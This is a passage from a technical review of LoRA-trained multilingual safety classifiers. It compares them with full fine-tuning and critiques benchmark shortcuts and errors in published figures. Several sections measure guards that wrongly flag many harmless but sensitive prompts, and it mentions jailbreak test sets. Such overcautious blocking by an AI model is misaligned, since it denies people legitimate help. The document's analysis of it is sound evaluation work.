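| CultureGuard, responses | harmful-F1 | 78.5 | 85.5 | 7 |

SEALGuard had the most room to improve because its base model, SeaLLM, rarely answered "unsafe" before fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 already judged safety fairly well when its prompt included the safety policy.

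The untrained SeaLLM may still have given harmful prompts higher scores than harmless ones, but not high enough to flag them. Shan and colleagues did not measure this directly, because they used the model's most likely first word as its classification and reported no threshold-free score.

The NeMo result suggests that part of the gain came from changing the set-up. With the same weights and no training, the new set-up raised the 7B model's F1 from 25.8 to 60.6, nearly half of the 72-point gain. But false alarms also rose, from about 1 to 8 percent of safe prompts, and the model still missed half of the unsafe ones. The new set-up made the model more likely to label prompts unsafe, but it did not make the model good at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones. LoRA training raised recall much further while keeping false alarms under 1 percent, so it did more than shift the threshold.

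CultureGuard's smaller gain may be close to the most that its test allows. Seven models with 27 billion parameters or more, none fine-tuned for this task, scored between 81 and 85 on the prompts, and PolyGuard scored 84.9. Since such different models score about the same, many of the remaining errors probably come from debatable labels. Joshi and colleagues also note that a general model may define "unsafe" differently from the people who labelled the data. If so, part of the 8-point gain would come from learning this dataset's definition, which is useful to anyone who wants that policy but is different from getting better at recognising harm.

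People also disagree about these labels. The annotators for the Salamandra guard reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. With that much disagreement, a score of 80 or 85 is believable for a good guard. SEALGuard's 98 is harder to explain, especially since it was trained on so few different prompts.

### Recognising harm or recognising the source

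In SEALGuard's training and test data, every safe prompt comes from Alpaca, and every unsafe prompt comes from BeaverTails or one of the four other harm datasets. A guard could therefore score well by learning to tell the datasets apart, without learning what makes a request harmful. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a pattern that predicts the label in the data at hand but has no necessary connection with it.

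Keeping all translations of a prompt in the same split stops the guard from memorising a prompt in Thai and then being tested on it in Lao. It does not remove the shortcut, because an unseen BeaverTails prompt still resembles other BeaverTails prompts. Translation probably doesn't remove it either, because differences in subject, length and phrasing largely survive. Google Translate may leave traces of its own, but on safe and unsafe prompts alike.

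The jailbreaks offer an even easier shortcut, because Shan and colleagues applied the nine tricks only to unsafe requests. The guard could learn to label a certain role-play script "unsafe" regardless of the request inside it. By the published counts, the training set has only about 80 different English jailbreaks, or roughly nine for each trick. Yet SEALGuard caught more than 95 percent of the test jailbreaks of every type. One would expect this result if it detected the fixed wording around the request, but a guard that classified requests by their content could do equally well.

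Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on almost the same combination of sources, with Alpaca as the safe class and the BeaverTails evaluation set as the harmful one. Their classifiers were probes, small models that read the internal vectors of a frozen language model. The probes were at least 99 percent accurate on new items from the same two sources, for all seven language models tested. They caught only 10 to 31 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a different dataset.

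Wang and colleagues found that such probes responded largely to how a request was phrased. A much cruder method, a naive Bayes classifier that just counts words and short phrases, was more than 95 percent accurate on most pairs of datasets. They also had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in requests with harmless ones, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests classified only 8 to 37 percent of the altered ones as harmless. That rose to between 83 and 100 percent when GPT-4o reworded the same harmless requests in a different style.

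When the researchers asked three of the language models whether a prompt was safe, the models recognised at least 96 percent of the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, a similar set, and almost never flagged ordinary instructions. But training on two contrasting sources had produced classifiers that did not use this knowledge.

Unlike a probe, a LoRA guard changes how the model processes a request and takes a written safety policy as input each time, so it may make better use of the information in the backbone. Wang and colleagues also worked only in English, with at most 500 items from each dataset. Their experiment shows that SEALGuard's main sources allow a shortcut that a classifier can learn, but it doesn't show that SEALGuard learned it.

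In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) looked for the same problem across 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts. Fomin trained probes on all but one dataset and tested them on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. With Llama 3.1 8B, ROC-AUC fell from 0.996 in a standard test to 0.912. Across the four models compared, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6 percent of the time, which also gives the label when a dataset is entirely harmful or entirely harmless.

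However, the gap also appeared in datasets that contain both kinds of prompt. Removing the 14 internal features that looked most like shortcuts barely changed the result, and Fomin doesn't claim that shortcuts cause the gap. New datasets may contain kinds of attack that the probe wasn't trained on. Either way, testing a classifier on sources it was trained on overestimates how well it will do on new ones.

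A fairer test of SEALGuard would leave one of the harm datasets out of training and include harmless questions about drugs, weapons or crime, since Alpaca's everyday instructions are a poor check on false alarms. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions that contain alarming words. SEALGuard's precision of 98.9 percent is weak evidence of how it would classify such questions.

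### How far the other tests go

CultureGuard and IndicGuard are less exposed to this problem, because most of their safe and unsafe examples come from the same original dataset. Their labels have a different weakness, because Joshi and colleagues discarded rewritten prompts when a panel of existing models disagreed with the original label. The remaining prompts are probably easier than average. PolyGuard was part of that panel, which may help explain why it scored almost as well as CultureGuard on CultureGuard's prompts.

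Joshi and colleagues also tested their guard, CultureGuard, on other teams' data. This makes their evidence stronger than a score on their own data alone, because guards tend to score better on tests their own team built. PolyGuard led CultureGuard by 84.7 to 79.3 on PolyGuard's own prompts, but CultureGuard averaged 87.7 to PolyGuard's 85.2 on four public test sets that neither team built.

The published recall and F1 figures imply that all the non-English items in three of the four test sets are harmful. A guard that flagged everything would score perfectly on those items, so they favor a low threshold and can't be used to measure false alarms. F1 also makes the misses look less serious. On XSafety, one of the three sets, CultureGuard has an F1 of 66 in Arabic but a recall of just under 50 percent. It caught 81 percent of the harmful prompts in English and about half in each of the six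 other languages. The real miss rate may be somewhat lower, because XSafety's designers meant it to test chat models' answers, and some of its prompts may be harmless in themselves.

Tests on familiar data can also understate the benefit of a larger backbone. On Kumar and colleagues' own test, the 7-billion-parameter PolyGuard scored only slightly higher than the 0.5-billion one on prompts, with F1 scores of 87.1 and 83.8. On translated prompts from MultiJail, an outside test, the scores were 86.4 and 73.6. Shan and colleagues concluded from a gap of less than one point that model size plays a comparatively minor role, but that may be true only of their test.

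### Whether LoRA deserves the credit

Shan and colleagues found that training a guard with LoRA on 14,800 labelled prompts worked better than written instructions or the NeMo toolkit, neither of which involved training. They call LoRA the most effective way to adapt a general model into a guard, but they didn't compare it with other ways of training. Full fine-tuning on the same prompts, a classification head on a frozen backbone, or even a word-counting classifier might have done as well or better. The word-counting classifier would have taken little effort to try and would have shown how easy the test was.

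The same applies to CultureGuard. Unlike the prompted backbone, the trained guard has adapters and was also trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. IndicGuard outperforms CultureGuard, but they differ in backbone, rank and training languages, any of which could have mattered more than LoRA.

The reports are good evidence that LoRA can produce guards that do well on data resembling their training data. Separate teams did this with different backbones and languages, some of them on cheap hardware. The reports don't isolate LoRA's own contribution, which would take an experiment that changes only the training method and keeps the backbone, examples and instructions the same.

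## A controlled experiment: LoRA against full fine-tuning for safety classification

Alderete and colleagues, from Fiddler AI and two universities, published a controlled comparison of LoRA and full fine-tuning in October 2026. They trained the same two small models on the same English prompts with each method. Full fine-tuning led by 2 to 3 points at the learning rates researchers usually choose. When the team tuned the learning rate for both methods on one of the models, the lead disappeared. With either method, the classifiers did much worse on prompts unlike their training data.

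### What the researchers held constant

The experiment used two Ettin models as backbones, each with about 400 million parameters. The encoder processes a whole text at once, so it can interpret each word using the words before and after it. The decoder reads from left to right and predicts the next word, as the chat models behind SEALGuard and CultureGuard do. Both were trained on the same mixture of 2 trillion tokens. LoRA trained 8.1 million adapter weights, while full fine-tuning updated all 396 million model weights, about fifty times as many.

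The training data came from Aegis 2.0, a collection of prompts that people had labelled safe or unsafe. After dropping prompts whose text the publisher had withheld, the researchers had 29,095 examples. They also found that 219 of the 1,964 test prompts appeared in the training data, 34 of them with a different label. Removing these and the withheld prompts left 1,709 for testing. IndicGuard's training and test sets have exactly as many items per language as Aegis 2.0's main training file and original test set, so IndicGuard's test set may include translations of prompts that the guard had trained on.

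Training begins from random values and takes the examples in random order, so two runs of the same recipe can differ by a point or more. Alderete and colleagues repeated most conditions with 15 seeds, the numbers that fix those random choices. Before any run, they also decided to count two methods as tied only if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lay entirely between −2 and +2 points. Without such a rule, a noisy experiment that finds no clear difference can be mistaken for evidence that the methods are equal.

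### The lead, and how tuning removed it

The conventional learning rates were 0.0002 for LoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. They follow *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024), which found that LoRA's best rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. The table gives balanced accuracy on the Aegis test prompts.

| Model and output | Learning rates | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Full minus LoRA (90% interval) |
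|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, classification head | conventional | 82.6 | 84.6 | +2.06 (1.17 to 2.95) |
| Decoder, classification head | conventional | 78.0 | 80.8 | +2.75 (1.87 to 3.64) |
| Decoder, generated verdict | conventional | 78.7 | 81.3 | +2.65 (1.59 to 3.70) |
| Decoder, verdict and reason | conventional | 82.7 | 82.6 | −0.08 (−1.25 to 1.08) |
| Encoder, classification head | tuned | 84.45 | 84.07 | −0.37 (−0.75 to 0.00) |

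The main test compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the encoder at conventional rates. Full fine-tuning was better, since the interval for its lead excludes zero. But the interval includes leads both smaller and larger than the 2-point margin, so the result was inconclusive by the team's own rule.

The researchers then trained the encoder with each method at six learning rates, using five seeds per rate, and scored the resulting models on a separate set of validation prompts.

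| Rate, as a multiple of the conventional one | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 86.3 | 85.9 |
| 1/4 | 86.9 | 86.8 |
| 1/2 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| 1 | 83.6 | 86.6 |
| 2.5 | 80.5 | 84.8 |
| 5 | 68.0 | 83.2 |

Both methods did best at a quarter of the conventional rate. At the conventional rate, LoRA scored more than 3 points lower, and full fine-tuning only 0.2 points lower.

With the better learning rates and 15 new runs each, LoRA scored 84.45 and full fine-tuning 84.07 on the test prompts. The interval for the difference fits inside the 2-point margin and would also fit inside a 1-point margin. Some of the change came from full fine-tuning, which scored 0.6 points lower than before, but the tuned LoRA encoder would trail even full fine-tuning's earlier 84.6 by only 0.2 points.

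The result for the decoder is less settled, which matters because most multilingual guards are decoders. Alderete and colleagues did not run the full search on it, but when they halved the conventional learning rate for the LoRA decoder that generates a verdict, its score rose from 78.7 to 80.4. That is about 1 point below full fine-tuning's 81.3, which might also improve with a better learning rate.

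### Why fixed learning rates mislead

The tenfold rule held in this experiment, where the best learning rates were 0.00005 for LoRA and 0.000005 for full fine-tuning. Both conventional rates were four times too high, but only LoRA performed much worse as a result. Comparing the methods at their conventional rates therefore mostly measures how well each one tolerates a bad rate, even though both rates are off by the same factor.

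LoRA's scores also varied more. At the conventional rate, its 15 encoder runs scored between 77.7 and 84.6, while full fine-tuning stayed between 83.9 and 85.2. Full fine-tuning led by 7.5 points with one seed and tied with another, so a study with a single run per method could have reported either result. Ten of the 15 LoRA runs scored below the worst run of full fine-tuning, so a few unlucky runs don't explain the average lead. Tuning cut the standard deviation of LoRA's scores from 2.0 points to 0.65.

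LoRA's conventional learning rate may have been too high partly because of its scaling factor. The team's square-root rule made the multiplier four times what the usual α/r would give. With Adam, that acts much like quadrupling the learning rate, and LoRA's best rate was a quarter of the conventional one. The scaling factor would not explain why full fine-tuning also peaked at a quarter of its conventional rate, but those scores hardly changed between a quarter and the full rate, so the position of that peak means little. The researchers kept α fixed and did not test this explanation.

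In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) surveyed 64 papers on improved versions of LoRA and found that 46 reported results at a single learning rate. They then tuned the learning rate for nine of these versions and for ordinary LoRA. On maths problems with a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the best scores of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other, although some methods needed learning rates ten times lower than others.

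Lee and colleagues explain the different rates by curvature, meaning how sharply the training loss bends around the model's current weights. Where the loss forms a narrow valley, a large step overshoots the bottom and lands on the opposite slope. The best rate η therefore tends to fall as the curvature rises:

η ∝ 1/λ

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and it measures curvature in the direction where the loss curves most sharply. Three of the LoRA versions had much larger values of λ than ordinary LoRA, so in theory they should need lower learning rates. The measurements compare versions of LoRA with each other, not with full fine-tuning, so they provide only a plausible explanation for why LoRA was more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning on the Ettin encoder.

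LoRA isn't always more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found that LoRA worked over a wider range of rates in reinforcement learning on maths problems, where a model learns from rewards for correct answers. A guard builder should therefore try several rates on held-out examples instead of relying on a convention. On the Ettin encoder, setting the rate too low was much safer than setting it too high. An eighth of the conventional rate lowered LoRA's score by about half a point, while five times the rate lowered it by 19 points. Bramhecha and colleagues trained IndicGuard at a tenth of the conventional LoRA rate, which is probably on the safer side, although the backbone, scaling and length of training all differ from those in the Ettin experiment.

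### Earlier comparisons

Hu and colleagues reported in 2021 that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on GPT-3, but later comparisons were less favourable. In their review of this work, Alderete and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ding, Qin and colleagues covering more than 100 tasks, in which LoRA averaged 1.96 points below full fine-tuning on T5-base, a small model. They also cite a 2022 study by Chen, Liu and colleagues, who gave both methods the same training procedure and 10 to 20 random seeds. In that study, LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

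The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning was wider on harder material. When Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics, LoRA fell behind at ranks 16 and 64. Rank 256 closed the gap when the training data consisted of instructions and answers, but not in continued pretraining on large amounts of raw text. Reproducing the weight changes from full fine-tuning would take 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

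Thinking Machines set out in 2025 to find when LoRA keeps up. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on instruction-following and reasoning data, at ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate in each condition. High-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning reduced the loss at nearly the same pace. Lower ranks followed the same curve for a while and then fell behind, at a point that came later as the rank rose. From this the company drew two conditions for LoRA to match full fine-tuning:

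- The adapters cover all layers, especially the feed-forward matrices.
- The adapters have more trainable values than the training data has information to store.

The one exception was that LoRA's performance fell more than full fine-tuning's with large batches, and a higher rank did not help. Both methods did best with small batches anyway. Across 14 models, LoRA's best learning rate was about 9.8 times that of full fine-tuning.

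The Ettin encoder met both conditions and trained with batches of only 16 examples, so the tie after tuning is consistent with what the Thinking Machines results predict. Those results cover training loss and maths rewards. The tuned Ettin comparison adds direct evidence that LoRA can also match full fine-tuning in the accuracy of safety verdicts, at least on one model and dataset. Chen and colleagues' figures show that a gap of around a point can remain on other tasks after careful tuning.

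Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that models trained with the two methods can score similarly but differ in their weights and in how much they forget. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) adds that the choice of learning rate can decide which method seems to forget less.

### Training the guard to give a reason

Alderete and colleagues also varied the decoder's output. In one format it generated only "safe" or "unsafe", and in another it added a one-sentence reason after the verdict. Ministral 3 8B, a larger language model, wrote the reasons for the training data after seeing each prompt and its human label. For example, it described a question about local traffic as a neutral request for travel information.

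LoRA gained 4.0 points from the longer answer, which brought it level with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning gained 1.3 points, with a 95 percent interval that just reaches zero. The researchers had expected the longer answer to widen LoRA's deficit, since a small adapter would have more to learn.

To find out which part of the reason mattered, the team retrained the LoRA decoder with substitutes.

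| Text after the verdict in training | Balanced accuracy | Share of the 4.0-point gain kept | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 78.7 | 0% | 66.0% |
| the same fixed sentence every time | 78.2 | none | 58.1% |
| a reason for another prompt, with any label | 80.3 | 42% | 44.3% |
| a reason for another prompt with the same label | 81.1 | 60% | 40.7% |
| the reason for this prompt | 82.7 | 100% | 29.1% |

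The fixed sentence was as long as an average reason, so length alone did not produce the gain. The decoder learned to predict the fixed sentence within a few hundred steps, after which the sentence added almost nothing to the loss. Borrowed reasons kept adding to the loss until the end of training, because the decoder could not predict them from the prompt.

Borrowed reasons helped, which is odd because they describe some other request. The decoders trained on them did not learn to explain anything. They reused stock reasons, with one decoder averaging one distinct reason per 23 test prompts and the other one per 100, and often attached the same text to both verdicts. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from practice at writing varied sentences about safety, and part from details that match the prompt. Alderete and colleagues suggest that a low-rank update may depend more than full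 fine-tuning does on a training signal that doesn't run out. They have not tested this, because they trained on the substitutes only with LoRA.

They also warn that the baseline was undertuned. The verdict-only decoder scored 80.4 when they retrained it at half the learning rate, which reduces the gain from giving reasons from 4.0 points to 2.3. They did not retrain the decoder that gives reasons, so the gain could be larger or smaller than 2.3 points if both decoders had good learning rates.

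The better baseline also casts doubt on the 42 and 60 percent figures. It scored about the same as the decoders trained on borrowed reasons, at 80.3 and 81.1, so a lower learning rate may have much the same effect as borrowed reasons. The substitute runs also used a later version of the software than the baseline. The team's checks could not rule out a shift of less than half a point between versions, and a shift that small could change the outcome for any of the three substitutes.

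The result is still promising for people who build guard models. They would need a larger model to write the reasons used in training, but the trained guard could stop after its first word and so run no slower than before.

### Prompts unlike the training data

The researchers compared their trained models with Ministral 3 8B, which received instructions but no safety training. They used three datasets from outside Aegis. WildJailbreak contains synthetic requests, many of them disguised attacks, and ToxicChat contains messages from real users. OR-Bench has a small set of toxic prompts and a larger set of harmless ones that look harmful, such as a request for a film scene in which a scientist runs hypothetical experiments ethically.

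The first three columns of scores give balanced accuracy. The trained models all used conventional learning rates.

| Model | Aegis | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | OR-Bench harmless prompts flagged | OR-Bench toxic prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, head, full | 84.6 | 69.6 | 82.4 | 27.1% | 92.7% |
| Encoder, head, LoRA | 82.6 | 63.8 | 79.1 | 37.9% | 89.0% |
| Decoder, head, LoRA | 78.0 | 54.5 | 75.4 | 61.7% | 78.4% |
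| Decoder, verdict, LoRA | 78.7 | 55.7 | 76.8 | 66.0% | 81.8% |
| Decoder, verdict and reason, LoRA | 82.7 | 69.0 | 84.5 | 29.1% | 88.4% |
| Ministral 3 8B, prompted for a verdict | 76.8 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 2.6% | 94.7% |

The eight trained conditions flagged between 27 and 66 percent of the harmless OR-Bench prompts. The prompted 8B model flagged 2 to 3 percent, and it caught more of the toxic prompts. A guard with the trained models' false-positive rate would block many legitimate questions about medicine, crime or chemistry, and no one could tell this from its score on Aegis.

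A guard might flag too much only because its threshold is badly set. For the models with a classification head, the researchers could check this with ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. They scored the 8B model by comparing the probabilities it gave to the two verdict words.

| Test set | Four trained models with a head | Prompted 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 0.87 to 0.93 | 0.86 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.56 to 0.77 | 0.90 |
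| ToxicChat | 0.84 to 0.93 | 0.95 |
| OR-Bench | 0.65 to 0.92 | 0.99 |

The trained models ranked prompts worse than the 8B model did on all three outside collections, a problem that changing the threshold cannot fix. Alderete and colleagues adjusted each trained model's threshold until it caught the same share of toxic OR-Bench prompts as the 8B model. The trained models then flagged 30 to 87 percent of the harmless prompts. The decoders that generate a verdict gave no score to rank by, so whether they have the same problem remains unknown.

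The training data may be part of the cause. Aegis 2.0 includes a file that repeats thousands of unsafe prompts, which raised the unsafe share of the training data to 59 percent, compared with 53 percent in the test set. The models were also fragile in a simpler way, losing 8 to 23 points when the Aegis test prompts were written entirely in capitals.

These results do not show that prompting beats training, because the 8B model is about twenty times larger than the Ettin models, comes from another family and may have seen the outside test sets during pretraining. SEALGuard and CultureGuard add LoRA to backbones of roughly that size, which may preserve more of what a large model has learned about harmless requests. This experiment did not test that possibility, which would require scoring an 8B model before and after LoRA training on the same data.

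The outside tests don't settle whether LoRA or full fine-tuning is better either. At conventional learning rates, the fully fine-tuned encoder did better on all three collections. The researchers report results for the tuned encoders only on Aegis, so it's unclear whether LoRA's deficit elsewhere would close in the same way. Over-refusal also varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 9 to 20 points, so a rate published from a single training run could have been quite different with another seed.

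### What this leaves open for multilingual guards

All of this evidence comes from English prompts, one training set and models of 400 million parameters. The Ettin models were at chance before training, whereas builders of multilingual guards usually start from a much larger chat model that can already judge safety to some degree. The task might be easier for LoRA with that starting point, but it might be harder in a language the backbone handles badly, which an English experiment can't test. The choice of backbone could matter more than the training method, since the Ettin encoder beat the decoder by 3.9 points with full fine-tuning.

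No published study appears to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning on a multilingual guard while holding the backbone, data and tuning effort equal. In the closest match, *Comparison between parameter-efficient techniques and full fine-tuning*, Razuvayevskaya, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained XLM-RoBERTa Large, a multilingual encoder, to classify news articles in six languages and tested it in nine. They searched for good settings for each method and averaged three runs. Full fine-tuning scored 2.0 F1 points higher at identifying an article's genre and 3.3 points higher at identifying how it framed its subject. LoRA scored 1.1 points higher at spotting persuasion techniques, but that difference was not statistically significant.

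These gaps are modest and come from small samples. The genre and framing tasks had only about 1,200 training articles, and some languages had around 30 test articles. The tenfold rule for learning rates did not hold on the genre task, where LoRA's chosen rate was slightly lower than full fine-tuning's.

In the three languages without training articles, full fine-tuning beat LoRA on all three tasks. By contrast, *Low-Rank Adaptation for Multilingual Summarization* (2023) reports that LoRA was better at writing summaries when the model had to work in a new language or had fewer than 1,000 examples. With plenty of data, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on a larger model and fell behind on a small one by the usual measure of word overlap. The two studies differ in task, model and data, and neither involves judging harm.

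*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) studies multilingual safety in a chat model, not a classifier. Fine-tuning was meant to make Gemma-2-2B-IT resist jailbreaks, but the share of jailbreaks that succeeded rose from 5.0 percent to 21.6 percent with LoRA and to 19.8 percent with full fine-tuning. In that one model, the training data caused the increase, and the choice of method made little difference.

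Computing costs are a minor obstacle to running the missing experiment at this scale. Alderete and colleagues paid $88.60 for 109 hours on rented graphics cards, including follow-ups. A multilingual version would also need test prompts written or checked by speakers of each language, which would probably cost far more than the computing.

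## Before-and-after measurements: what the backbone keeps and what it loses

Few guard builders have measured whether LoRA leaves the backbone's general ability intact, though the claim is common. Shan and colleagues make it for SEALGuard, but their before-and-after comparison covers only safety verdicts. "General ability" also covers at least four things, and a guard can keep one while losing another.

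| Ability | Example | What guard builders have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended generation | answering an ordinary question in Thai | usually nothing, though some designs rule out any change |
| Understanding other languages | seeing that a Japanese request asks for a weapon | safety verdicts in each language, which test this only indirectly |
| Judging harmless but sensitive text | passing a question about killing weeds | false alarms after training, rarely before |
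| Following a changed safety policy | allowing questions about drugs on a medical site | Llama Guard with new categories in its prompt, but not SEALGuard, CultureGuard or IndicGuard |

Which losses matter depends on how the model is used. A guard that only gives verdicts can lose the ability to write essays without becoming less useful, but it still has to understand languages such as Thai. If the same model also chats with users, its writing ability matters too.

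### One backbone for chat and moderation

A phone may have enough memory for a small chat model but not for a separate guard with billions of weights. Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Guard*, therefore used one backbone for both jobs. Their system works as follows:

1. The chat model turns the text x into vectors with its embedding table φ, processes them in its layers f, and scores possible next words with its output layer. This is the chat path, h_chat(f(φ(x))).
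2. Training adds LoRA adapters to the query and key matrices in the attention layers, which turns f into f′. It also adds a new output layer, h_guard, with one score for "unsafe" and one for each of 14 harm categories. Only the adapters and the new output layer change during training.
3. To check a message, the software switches the adapters on and computes h_guard(f′(φ(x))).
4. To write an answer, it switches the adapters off and goes back to h_chat(f(φ(x))).

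The chat path uses the same weights as before, so guard training cannot change what the chat model would write. This holds for any rank, training data or language, as long as nobody merges the adapters into the backbone. Users can still miss out on answers if the guard blocks harmless questions.

The design saves memory more than computation. The adapters change the vectors from the first layer onwards, so the guard has to process the conversation separately instead of reusing the chat model's computations.

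Elesedy and colleagues trained adapters of rank 32 on about 24,700 prompt-response pairs from BeaverTails. They compared the adapters with Meta's Llama Guard 3 on test items from the same dataset, taking the median of three runs.

| Guard | Weights added to the chat system | AUPRC | Recall | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard on Llama 3.2 1B | 3 million | 94 | 85% | 16% |
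| LoRA-Guard on Llama 3.2 3B | 9 million | 95 | 82% | 11% |
| LoRA-Guard on Llama 3.1 8B | 10 million | 95 | 88% | 15% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1 billion | 88 | 49% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 8 billion | 89 | 52% | 3% |

The adapters also did better than a new output layer alone, so the chat model's existing vectors were not enough. LoRA-Guard had an advantage in the comparison with Llama Guard 3 because it had trained on data from the same source as the test set. On a different set of prompts, from OpenAI, the largest LoRA-Guard had an AUPRC of 86, compared with 94 for Llama Guard 3 8B. Both were weak on ToxicChat, at 36 and 32.

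Elesedy and colleagues report that LoRA-Guard flagged about half of the harmless prompts in OpenAI's set, but that rate is inconsistent with the precision and recall in the same table. If 61 percent of the prompts are harmful, as the Llama Guard figures imply, the precision and recall give a rate of just under a fifth. Either way, a guard can preserve the chat model perfectly and still be inaccurate on new data.

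A later design, *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, also uses adapters to make the chat model's own answers safer, which can lower their quality. When the developers combined the guard with the safety adapter, the system kept 98 percent of its performance on MTBench, a test of conversation, while its safety score on a set of harmful requests rose by 93 percent.

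### An English-trained guard in other languages

The clearest sign of loss comes from two models with the same backbone, Llama 3.1 8B. Joshi and colleagues gave the ordinary chat version written safety instructions and compared it with NVIDIA's earlier guard, which was trained on English safety data. The table gives harmful-F1 scores on the CultureGuard test.

| Model and languages | Prompts | Responses |
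|---|---|---|
| Chat model with instructions, all nine languages | 77.6 | 78.5 |
| English-trained guard, all nine languages | 63.9 | 79.0 |
| English-trained guard, English only | 86.3 | 87.3 |
| English-trained guard, average of the other eight | 61.1 | 77.9 |

The chat model's scores are not broken down by language, but its overall average was 77.6, so it must have averaged at least 74.8 on prompts in the other eight languages, even if it scored a perfect 100 in English. The English-trained guard scored at least 13 points lower on prompts in those eight languages. English safety training seems to have made the model worse at classifying non-English prompts than it was with instructions alone.

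The results on responses are evidence against one possible explanation, that the model broadly lost its understanding of other languages. In Thai, the guard scored 58.4 on prompts but 78.2 on responses with the same weights, and a model that no longer understood Thai should do badly on both. A partial loss is still possible, because responses are usually longer and may contain more obvious clues.

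A downward shift in the guard's scores on non-English prompts would explain the pattern better. On MultiJail, where every prompt is harmful, the guard caught 92 percent in English but 43 percent in Arabic, 46 percent in Thai and 55 percent in Chinese. On Japanese prompts in the CultureGuard test, its F1 was 50.0, so it caught about a third of the harmful ones if nearly everything it flagged was harmful. It may still have scored harmful Japanese prompts higher than harmless ones, even if most of both fell below the threshold. Joshi and colleagues report only F1 and recall for this guard, so we can't tell how much of the loss a lower threshold would recover.

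A difference in policy does not explain the gap well. If the chat model's criteria for "unsafe" differ from the labellers', that should lower its score, yet it did better. The English-trained guard scored 86.3 in English, so it had clearly learned the policy well enough to reach that score.

Prompt wording is harder to rule out. The chat model received CultureGuard's instructions, whereas a finished guard normally comes with its own. Wording can change how readily a model outputs "unsafe", as the NeMo results for SeaLLM showed. Wording alone can't explain why a guard does well in English and badly in Japanese, but English instructions might work less well with a Japanese message after English-only training.

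The most likely explanation is that training led the guard to associate "unsafe" with English requests and to use the label too rarely in other languages. Training the same backbone on translated examples avoided the damage. The comparison provides little evidence about LoRA itself, because it doesn't test whether full fine-tuning on the same English data would have done more or less harm.

### IndicGuard's false alarms

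Bramhecha and colleagues report that IndicGuard has a 0.00 percent over-refusal rate on XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that look dangerous and some unsafe ones, but the other figures in their table show an error in the count. If the rate were correct, it would be strong evidence that the guard can tell a sensitive subject from a harmful request.

| Published figure | Counts that match it |
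|---|---|
| 58.44% of all prompts refused | 263 of 450 |
| 58.57% of unsafe prompts refused | 263 of 449 |
| 41.33% "unsafe compliance" | 186 of 450 |
| 58.67% of all verdicts correct | 264 of 450 |
| 100% of safe prompts passed | 1 of 1 |

All five percentages are consistent with an evaluation that counted 449 prompts as unsafe and one as safe. The standard XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, so at least 63 of IndicGuard's 263 flags fell on safe prompts, an over-refusal rate of at least 25 percent. If it caught only 180 of the unsafe prompts, the rate would be 33 percent.

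This is calculated from the published table, assuming the team used the standard 450 prompts. An error in reading the dataset's labels seems the most likely cause. Rescoring the saved verdicts with the correct labels would give the true rate without new training.

Bramhecha and colleagues also argue that because IndicGuard's mean F1 scores on prompts and responses differ by only 0.0046, it isn't too cautious. Similar F1 scores are no evidence of this, since a guard that flags too many harmless items in both tasks could have them too.

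Flagging 25 percent or more of harmless prompts would be a serious problem for a chat service, but the rate alone doesn't show that LoRA caused the problem. Nobody has published the same test for the Gemma model before fine-tuning, and it might already have flagged many of these prompts. On a similar test, the much smaller English classifiers that Alderete and colleagues trained also flagged at least a quarter of the harmless prompts, both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning.

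### Whether a guard can follow a changed policy

A company may want to permit something labelled unsafe in the training data, or forbid something labelled safe. Inan and colleagues showed that Llama Guard could adapt to another organisation's categories when they were included in its prompt. LoRA-Guard can't do this because its harm categories are outputs with trained weights, and Elesedy and colleagues say that a new set of categories would require retraining.

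SEALGuard, CultureGuard and IndicGuard all take their policy as text, so in principle a builder could edit it. But their training does little to make them depend on that text. IndicGuard's training prompt, for example, lists the same 23 categories every time, and a model can learn the right verdicts without using a policy that never changes. The reports on these three guards don't include a test with an altered policy, such as removing the drugs category and checking whether the guard then passes questions about drugs.

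Adapting an existing guard instead of a chat model could damage distinctions the guard has already learned. Jha's *guard-lora-t1c-mlp* describes a LoRA adapter for the smallest Qwen3Guard that made the guard lose one of its output classes, even though the adapter changed only the feed-forward layers. One developer's model card is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the problem is worth checking for, because a guard that stops using a class such as "controversial" can no longer apply a policy that depends on it.

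### Image tests after training on text

*SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. It trained three guards for Southeast Asia using only text. Their backbones could also process images, so it tested the finished guards on English safety tests that combine pictures and text. The table gives AUPRC for each backbone and for the guard made from it.

| Test | 4B model | 8B model | 12B model |
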